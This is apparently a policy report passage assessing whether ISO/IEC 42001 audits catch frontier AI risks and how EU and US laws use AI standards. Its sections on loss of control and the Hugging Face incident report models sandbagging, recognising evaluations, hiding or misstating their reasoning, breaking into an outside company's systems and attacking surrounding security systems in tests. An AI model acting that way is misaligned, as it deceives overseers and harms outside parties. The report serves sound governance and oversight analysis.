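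IBM's announcement also shows how easily a management certificate can sound like approval of a product. It quotes an IBM vice-president calling Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar". The announcement explains elsewhere that the auditors certified the system IBM uses to manage Granite. They did not certify the models, and the rules prohibit clients from implying otherwise.

### Why companies want the certificate

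Most companies seem to seek certification because their customers ask for it. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) observes that clients therefore usually scope their ISO certificates around the services their customers use. They may choose a wider scope, but they have less commercial reason to pay for an audit of research or internal tools that customers never see.

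Microsoft's programme for checking its suppliers requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for certain high-risk uses of AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Companies also hope that a certificate will save them from answering each potential customer's questions about AI separately, much as ISO 9001 spared manufacturers repeated inspections.

Slow or uncertain legislation adds to the demand. An executive at Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA, a policy research centre, that standards gave the company a structure for managing risk while detailed laws lagged behind. A certificate can also reassure a buyer who cannot inspect an AI developer, but CEPA notes that certification does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent people from misusing Claude.

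The number of certified organisations is harder to establish. CEPA names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified, but gives no total. A total also wouldn't show how much each certificate covers, since Microsoft's certificate for two products would count the same as one covering everything a company does with AI.

The growth of the certification industry shows more clearly in accreditation. The American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first certification body for the standard, Schellman, in 2024. Britain's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026, and by June Schellman reported that it had British accreditation too. In Europe, the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), has published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. Between August and October, the European standards body CEN consulted on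 adopting the rules for auditors (*prEN ISO/IEC 42006*, 2026). Both are separate from EN 18286, a European standard for the legal duties of companies that provide high-risk AI.

Rapid growth gives companies a reason to look for quick ways to prepare for an audit. In 2026, the compliance company Delve faced allegations of fabricated audit evidence. The allegations do not establish that anyone obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with invented records. But ISO/IEC 42001 audits rely heavily on documents, so fabricated records would seriously undermine them. An auditor who suspected fabrication could ask the engineers to repeat a recorded test, or compare the test report with the event logs the AI system produced at the time.

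## Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would catch frontier AI risks

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can reveal that a developer failed to assess a frontier risk or broke its own rules for handling one. It is much less likely to reveal that a model is dangerous, and the auditor cannot stop the model's training or release. How much these limits matter depends on the risk.

| Risk | Must the developer look for it? | Would the audit reveal it? | Would a finding stop training or release? |
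|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | Yes, as foreseeable misuse, but it chooses the tests | Missing tests, probably; weak tests, probably not | Only if the developer's own rules require it |
| Loss of human control | Only in general terms, as a possible effect on society | Ignored warnings, perhaps; hidden behaviour, very unlikely | Only if the developer's own rules require it |
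| Theft of model weights | Only through its general risk assessment | Careless access, probably; a way in for skilled intruders, unlikely | Only if the developer's own rules require it |
| Models used only inside the company | Only if the certificate's scope includes them | Not if they are outside the scope | Outside the scope, there would be no finding |

The last column varies little because a certification body can refuse or withdraw a certificate but has no authority over a training run. If the developer's own policy requires it to stop training, an auditor can at least object when the developer continues.

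### Help with biological or cyber attacks

The impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, and a frontier developer could hardly call these attacks unforeseeable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks both. If the assessment of a leading general-purpose model did not mention them, an auditor would have good grounds to report a nonconformity.

The standard gives much less guidance on how to look for these risks. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating the risks of AI systems, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical classification of AI failures and no way to score a system's risk. The developer therefore chooses the tests, and the auditor has to judge whether they were adequate.

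In 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to the company's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), one round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Any auditor could have found the delay by checking dates, but the missing techniques matter more, and only someone who knows how such tests work would notice them.

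Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The first tester may keep a complete, honest and signed record and still badly understate what a patient attacker could do. UL's tests of aluminium wire had a similar fault, because engineers tightened the screws more carefully than electricians did.

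The rules for certification bodies do not specifically require anyone on the audit team to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. According to NABCB, the certification body decides which technical areas an audit involves. These can be fields such as language processing and computer vision, or uses such as fraud detection and healthcare. The team must also know the risks of the client's line of business. A conscientious certification body could read this as requiring a biosecurity or cybersecurity specialist for an audit of a frontier developer, and it may bring one in as a technical expert. But a less demanding one could send people with only a general understanding of language models.

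### Loss of human control

Loss of control could occur if a model pursued goals its developer did not intend and got around attempts to correct it. No requirement in the standard mentions this danger. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with American guidance and European law, notes that an annex to the standard lists sources of AI risk such as lack of explainability and model drift, a gradual decline in a model's reliability. A developer could address both without considering whether its model might sabotage its safety research.

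Test records are also weaker evidence for this risk, because a model may behave differently under test. OpenAI's framework calls this behaviour "sandbagging" when it makes evaluation results misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. A frontier developer could therefore pass on a mistaken result in good faith, whereas PIP, the breast implant manufacturer, deceived its auditors.

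Even a developer's own specialists can find it difficult to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outside auditor with a few days to assess the whole company is unlikely to do better.

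An audit is more useful for checking what staff do about warnings. If a developer's monitoring software flagged 40 suspicious actions by a model in one month, the auditor could count how many staff had investigated and ask why five were still open. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, staff and federal inspectors had evidence of corrosion for years and did not act on it. An auditor who follows up unexplained warnings could catch a similar failure without fully understanding the model.

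### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring, and can try to train it to stop refusing requests.

None of the 38 controls deals specifically with protecting model weights. Developers must consider theft if their risk assessment identifies it, and many would rely on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, which is a good start but not enough by itself. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) distinguishes existing security controls that already address AI risks, controls that need supplementing, and new controls for threats that AI creates.

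A customer also needs to check what the security certificate covers. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes ISO/IEC 27001 certification for the systems supporting two versions of ChatGPT and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The page does not mention the computers on which OpenAI trains new models. Those computers may be just as secure, but the page does not show that they are.

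Auditors are probably better prepared for this risk than for the other three. Many have audited information security for years and know how to check who has access to a sensitive file, whether former employees have lost their access, and whether a second person approved each request. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to require several people to authorise access to its model weights. An auditor could test such a requirement by choosing a few requests and looking for the approvals.

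An auditor who checks approvals learns little about whether a well-funded attacker could bypass the approval system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most dangerous models make theft unlikely to succeed even for attackers with ample staff and money. The best way to test that is to hire skilled people to attempt the theft. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this test, though a developer could add it as its own control.

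### Models used only inside the company

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. An Anthropic representative told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company also raised its rating for one group of risks, including AI tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

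Whether an ISO auditor would examine an internal model that is stronger than the developer's products depends on the certificate's scope statement. If the scope covers only products on sale, auditors can do their work properly and never learn that the stronger model exists. A developer that includes internal models in the scope must assess their risks and effects as it does for its products.

Annual visits can also come too late. A developer might finish a model in February, use it for research until September and replace it before the auditors return in December. The records would remain, but any harm would already have happened. In principle, Anthropic's policy works faster, because the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases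 for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

### Safety frameworks with named thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework that names dangerous capabilities and links them to safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 does neither.

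| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers? | Those the organisation identifies | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| What happens at a threshold? | The organisation decides | Planned safeguards, plus stricter ones recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
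| Are internal models included? | If they are in scope | Yes, if significantly riskier than earlier ones | Yes, especially at Critical |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Designated managers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |

OpenAI's thresholds are fairly concrete. A model reaches High for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

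Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its first threshold resembles OpenAI's and covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. But the strictest safeguards are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

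Anthropic makes a serious argument for the change, which is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company also still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. But the change leaves an auditor with fewer firm promises to enforce.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, takes a similar approach and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

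These frameworks share a weakness with the standard, because the developer that sets a threshold can also move it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review, so the revisions did not only weaken the policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August.

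A list of named dangers can also leave some out. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks, though the company assesses its models' cyber capabilities elsewhere. OpenAI's three main categories do not include manipulation of the public, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

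### From a dangerous test result to the certificate

Suppose a certified developer finishes a new model in January. Its testers recruit people with basic technical training and give them harmless tasks that resemble the steps of an attack. The model raises their success rate by 25 percentage points, from 20 per cent with ordinary search tools to 45 per cent.

The developer then compares this result with its risk criteria. The risk is unacceptable if the developer had set its limit at 15 points, but acceptable if it had set the limit at 30, in which case it may release the model. An auditor could object to a limit of 30 that nobody had justified, or to one that managers raised in the week of the test. The auditor would find it harder to object if the developer had recorded its reasons a year earlier.

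If the limit was 15, the developer has to treat the risk. It could delay the release, limit access to approved customers or add a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In ISO's vocabulary, treatment also includes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else, such as an insurer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore uses "mitigation" instead, meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

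The developer adds a filter that blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests and repeats the trial. The model's advantage falls to eight points, well below the limit. But each participant made only one or two requests. If an attacker tries ten wordings of a request, and the filter has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65 per cent. The second trial's result is genuine, but the trial was too easy a test of the filter.

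The designated managers read the result, approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The developer releases the model in March.

The auditors arrive in November for their yearly visit. A new model is a major change, so they should ask about it if it is in scope. They may not see everything, because the developer can ask to withhold some records, including those on how well its safeguards work. It might reasonably withhold the details of an attack and provide a summary.

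The auditors find a risk limit, two sets of test results, a treatment plan and the right signatures, so they would probably record no nonconformity. An experienced tester might question the second trial and could argue that the method did not produce the "valid" results the standard requires, but a general auditor would probably see a risk that the developer had identified, treated and tested again.

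The audit would be much more effective if the developer had skipped the second trial. Skipping it would be a clear breach, and possibly a major nonconformity. If the developer then refused to run the trial, it could eventually lose its certificate. Customers might leave, but the model, released eight months earlier, could stay on sale.

#### The same steps at OpenAI

OpenAI did something similar with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin.

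On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In one evaluation, the model had found and used two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI still concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, and OpenAI had further safeguards for requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

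Because OpenAI had published its definition of Critical more than a year before, outsiders could compare what it did with what it had promised. But OpenAI itself decided that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough.

The release came 27 days after the first announcement. A yearly audit starting on a random date would have about a 7 per cent chance of beginning in that period, so an ISO auditor would almost certainly have reviewed the decision only after customers had the model.

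A later review could still be useful. OpenAI's framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards for Critical models, but the company describes a partial pause, in which it stopped certain training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This may be consistent with the framework if OpenAI specified the safeguards early enough. An auditor could ask when it did so and compare that date with the training logs. That check would require access and persistence more than expertise in cyberattacks.

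### The best case for the standard

Supporters of the standard can reasonably argue that its open risk criteria are an advantage. A developer can adopt the thresholds in its own safety framework as its ISO risk criteria, and the auditor then has to check whether it follows them. The standard itself doesn't need to be revised each time researchers discover a new danger. The requirement to consider foreseeable misuse can also cover dangers that the developer's thresholds omit.

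The standard also requires the company to assign responsibility to named people, monitor its safeguards, and correct failures. These duties matter because a threshold is useless if nobody has the job of running the test. Anthropic seems to value this sort of check, since its policy commits it to an outside review about once a year that will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." An ISO audit could check many of the same things, and the certification body would have to follow published rules on competence and conflicts of interest.

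*CORTEX* cites studies reporting gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust in ordinary organisations, including logistics firms and clinics. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK based the management of its AI assistant partly on its existing information security system. In that system, staff periodically rate risks by likelihood and impact. This is sensible for an assistant whose mistakes staff can count and correct, but the likelihood of a model escaping control is harder to rate because there is no record of past cases to work from.

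The main objection is that a developer does not have to include its safety framework in what it certifies. It could certify the team that runs its chatbot and leave out the researchers who train its next model. It could also define unacceptable risk so loosely that no result would count. An auditor can challenge plainly unreasonable criteria, but most disputes about frontier risk involve criteria that reasonable people could defend.

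Auditing a company against its own promises may also discourage clear ones. An auditor can easily find a breach of a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but hardly anything would breach a promise to take "appropriate action". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version along these lines. The critique welcomes the framework's coverage of internal use, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that they work.

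The case for the standard is therefore good only if the audit's scope includes research and internal use and the developer has already set demanding thresholds. The audit would then provide a useful outside check on whether staff keep to those thresholds. If neither condition is met, the certificate provides almost no information about frontier risk.

### Two troubling reports about certified companies

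Anthropic and OpenAI, both certified, had trouble with unreleased models in 2026.

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

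The report does not establish that the auditors failed. The models may not have existed when the auditors last visited, or may have been outside the scope. Staff had noticed the danger and were arguing about it, and the companies were taking some action. A management system can be working as intended even when staff do not know how to solve a problem.

Less than a week later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The company made the decision itself, and pausing general release does not by itself end internal use.

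Earlier in the year, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to *Path to Astra*, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented this. Those safeguards were not in place during the internal testing that led to the break-in. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. Without its usual safeguards, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did.

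This is stronger evidence of a management failure than the Axios report, because the agents harmed an outside company, but it does not show that the ISO audit was poor. OpenAI's public description of its certificate does not make clear whether the auditors were supposed to examine the testing environment. Even if they were, they might have sampled other projects or visited before anyone set up this test.

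There is also little to compare these companies with, because so many leading AI companies have the certificate. Serious incidents will often involve a certified company whether or not certification helps, and a year without any at these companies would not show that the audits worked.

To show that an audit failed, an investigator would need to know what the auditors could have seen. Suppose OpenAI's rules had prohibited agents under test from connecting to the internet, the testing environment was within the audit's scope, and the logs recorded repeated connections before the audit. Auditors who read those logs and reported no nonconformity would have failed. Proving this would require the confidential audit report and the company's records.

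## How AI standards are being written into law, 2024 to 2026

The European Union passed its AI law before the standards meant to support it existed, so European companies have had to wait for a private committee to spell out how to comply. With Medicare's deemed status, the private programme existed before the law. American states rely much less on standards and mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

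### From a legal duty to an official citation

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Article 17, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with procedures for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents, but the Act leaves the technical detail to standards.

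The European Commission, the EU's executive, described how standards are developed to support EU law in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to a recognised standards body. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft the text or vote.

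Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and normally to a formal vote of the national bodies. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the Act, using a checklist that includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

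Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission notes in its revised request. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on quality management. The law presumes that the company's procedures are adequate, so a regulator that doubts them has to find something wrong with them. The standard is voluntary, and a competitor may use its own procedures, but it then has to show that they meet the Act, which is much harder than following the standard.

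The presumption can apply to a system that no outsider has inspected. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. The company selling the ranking software may therefore have had no outside inspection, whereas an accredited American hospital has at least had surveyors on its wards.

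### Late standards and postponed duties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, having missed both deadlines, adopt emergency measures |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties, and CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
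| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The original deadline was unrealistic. A European standard takes six years to develop on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), and the Commission had allowed less than two. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was faster than average, taking about three years and five months from request to citation. But the legislators had fixed when the duties would begin without knowing whether the standards would be ready.

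The emergency measures saved time partly by limiting outside comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition. A fault that a trade union pointed out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first version to gain legal force.

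Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. The regulation gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing compliance. Duties for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Duties for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028. Slow work in a private committee therefore helped delay public protection by a year or more.

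CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 under Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the standard's citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

This was the first AI standard to be cited under the Act, and the others were still in development in late October. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but not those for software accuracy or cybersecurity, which are matters for other standards.

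### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not do the same job. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that the international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission added that the two management systems have different overall objectives and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting Article 17.

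The first point is slightly unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment. The second is stronger, because ISO/IEC 42001 serves the company's own AI objectives, whereas a quality management system under the Act is meant to ensure that the provider meets its legal duties to other people, whether or not those duties suit its objectives.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the European standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Its structure follows Article 17, according to webinar slides from BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company. The slides show that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers the article's requirement for a legal compliance strategy, including the procedure for assessing conformity. BSI sells certification and so has an interest in emphasising such gaps, but this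 one is to be expected given the purpose of the ISO standards.

The two standards overlap, and CEPA expects companies to adopt both, using ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure customers around the world and EN 18286 to satisfy European law. Large companies can afford the duplication, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

EN 18286 is still a management standard and shares some limits with the ISO standard. The Act requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable" but sets no numerical limit on bias in hiring systems. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can complete every prescribed step for finding bias and still cause harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that process standards make outcomes harder to enforce.

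Under the Commission's checklist, standards should preferably set requirements for a product's design and properties rather than for the company that makes it. A quality management standard can hardly meet that preference. The mismatch arises because Article 17 requires a management system. Forthcoming standards on matters such as cybersecurity could do more to specify what the AI itself must achieve.

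### A separate code for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules concern particular uses of AI. The main European rules for frontier models are the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, as a practical way to comply. But the European Parliament research service notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, so a company that signs the code has a weaker legal position than one that follows a cited standard.

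The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

This chapter is far more specific about frontier risk than ISO/IEC 42001. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also write a safety and security framework, define levels of risk, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The signatory still sets its own risk levels, but it must assess loss of control even if its managers would not have thought of it.

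The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the chapter also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An ISO auditor might accept a named safety manager with a clear job description, but the code also requires that the manager have enough computing power to run the tests.

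#### What the code asks of outside evaluators

Signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. These evaluators examine the model itself, which ISO auditors need not do. After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards. Access to the less protected versions is useful because a filter can hide what a model can do.

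A signatory need not appoint outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its results. This second exemption is understandable in a field with few specialists, but it could weaken the requirement most for the newest dangers, which the fewest people know how to test.

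The developer also chooses its evaluators, and the code has no equivalent of the random assignment and repeat measurements that improved reporting in Gujarat. The AI Office can at least read the developer's report and ask questions. Its powers to enforce the Act's duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

### What American states require

The United States has no general AI law and relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance, as CEPA notes. Colorado came closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 legal weight. Its AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, addressed discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that used high-risk AI for such decisions had to run a risk management programme. The law named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was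 reasonable.

The same frameworks supported a defence for a company that found and corrected a violation through its own testing or review, provided it otherwise complied with one of them or an equivalent. This was narrower than Europe's presumption, because the company also had to find and fix the fault. It rewarded companies for looking for violations, which a certificate alone may not do. Because the defence depended on complying with a framework, a certificate would have been useful evidence of compliance but not a substitute for it. Colorado's legislators repeatedly revisited the law, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a state can use a private standard than of whether doing so prevents discrimination.

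California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier AI directly. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how it uses national standards, international standards and industry good practice. A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework, but the law does not treat a certificate as proof of compliance.

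SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The framework it requires must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer's report on a new model must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none could simply report that. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave out of its scope.

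The law's main strength is that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and vague promises are hard to breach, as they are in an ISO audit. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

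New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could develop the expertise to recognise weak protocols, which a publication requirement alone does not provide.

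### State-approved verifiers and a federal proposal

Some legislators want private inspectors to have a more formal role. SB 813, which California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to set safety requirements for AI and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their AI caused.

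Supporters of such bills can argue that the state would struggle to hire enough AI specialists, and that a private body can revise its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. UL, for example, had a usable hoverboard standard within months of the first widely reported fires. The bill would also give developers a reason to volunteer for a demanding inspection.

The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify. A bill like SB 813 would limit the courts' power under *T.J. Hooper* to find a whole industry careless, in exchange for a certificate. If developers could also choose among several approved verifiers, each verifier would have a reason to be lenient. The trade would be more reasonable if the state assigned the verifier, repeated some of its tests and removed the protection from any developer that had withheld evidence.

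In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

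No ISO certification body has the power to block training. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to work before a new model began to influence its successor.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic already employs many safety researchers and could meet such rules more easily than a new competitor. It would also probably strongly influence what counts as an adequate test. *Hydrolevel* showed how a company can use a safety rule against a rival.

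But the proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, an unusual request from a company that only wants an advantage. The risk of regulatory capture depends largely on details that legislators could control, such as who writes the tests, who appoints the evaluators and whether smaller developers are exempt. Rejecting compulsory testing would do little to reduce the largest companies' influence, because they would still be judging their own models.

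### Who writes the European standards

The same concern applies to JTC 21, whose members include employees of companies that will have to follow its standards. Corporate Europe Observatory searched social media and other online sources for people who claimed to work on the committee, and in January 2025 published a count of 143:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
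| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Consultants are a particular problem because they do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

The count is incomplete. The European Commission said that month that more than 200 experts had registered, and people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. But the Commission acknowledged that industry held the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. That claim is based on a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

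Some of the difference may come from how each count treated consultants, since a self-employed consultant could count as independent. Membership may also have changed. The committee's list is not enough to settle the question, because it records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. There is no reliable figure for government seats either. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers, and it holds no statistics on national authorities.

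A large company's advantage is also greater than the numbers show. A firm with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies with an internal AI policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

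#### The case for industry experts

The European Commission argues that writing standards requires people who know how companies build AI. An engineer is more likely than a lawyer to know which test would reveal discrimination in a hiring system and whether a company could run it on every new version. Companies are also the main users of the standards. If the Commission applied the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, employees of AI providers could not take part.

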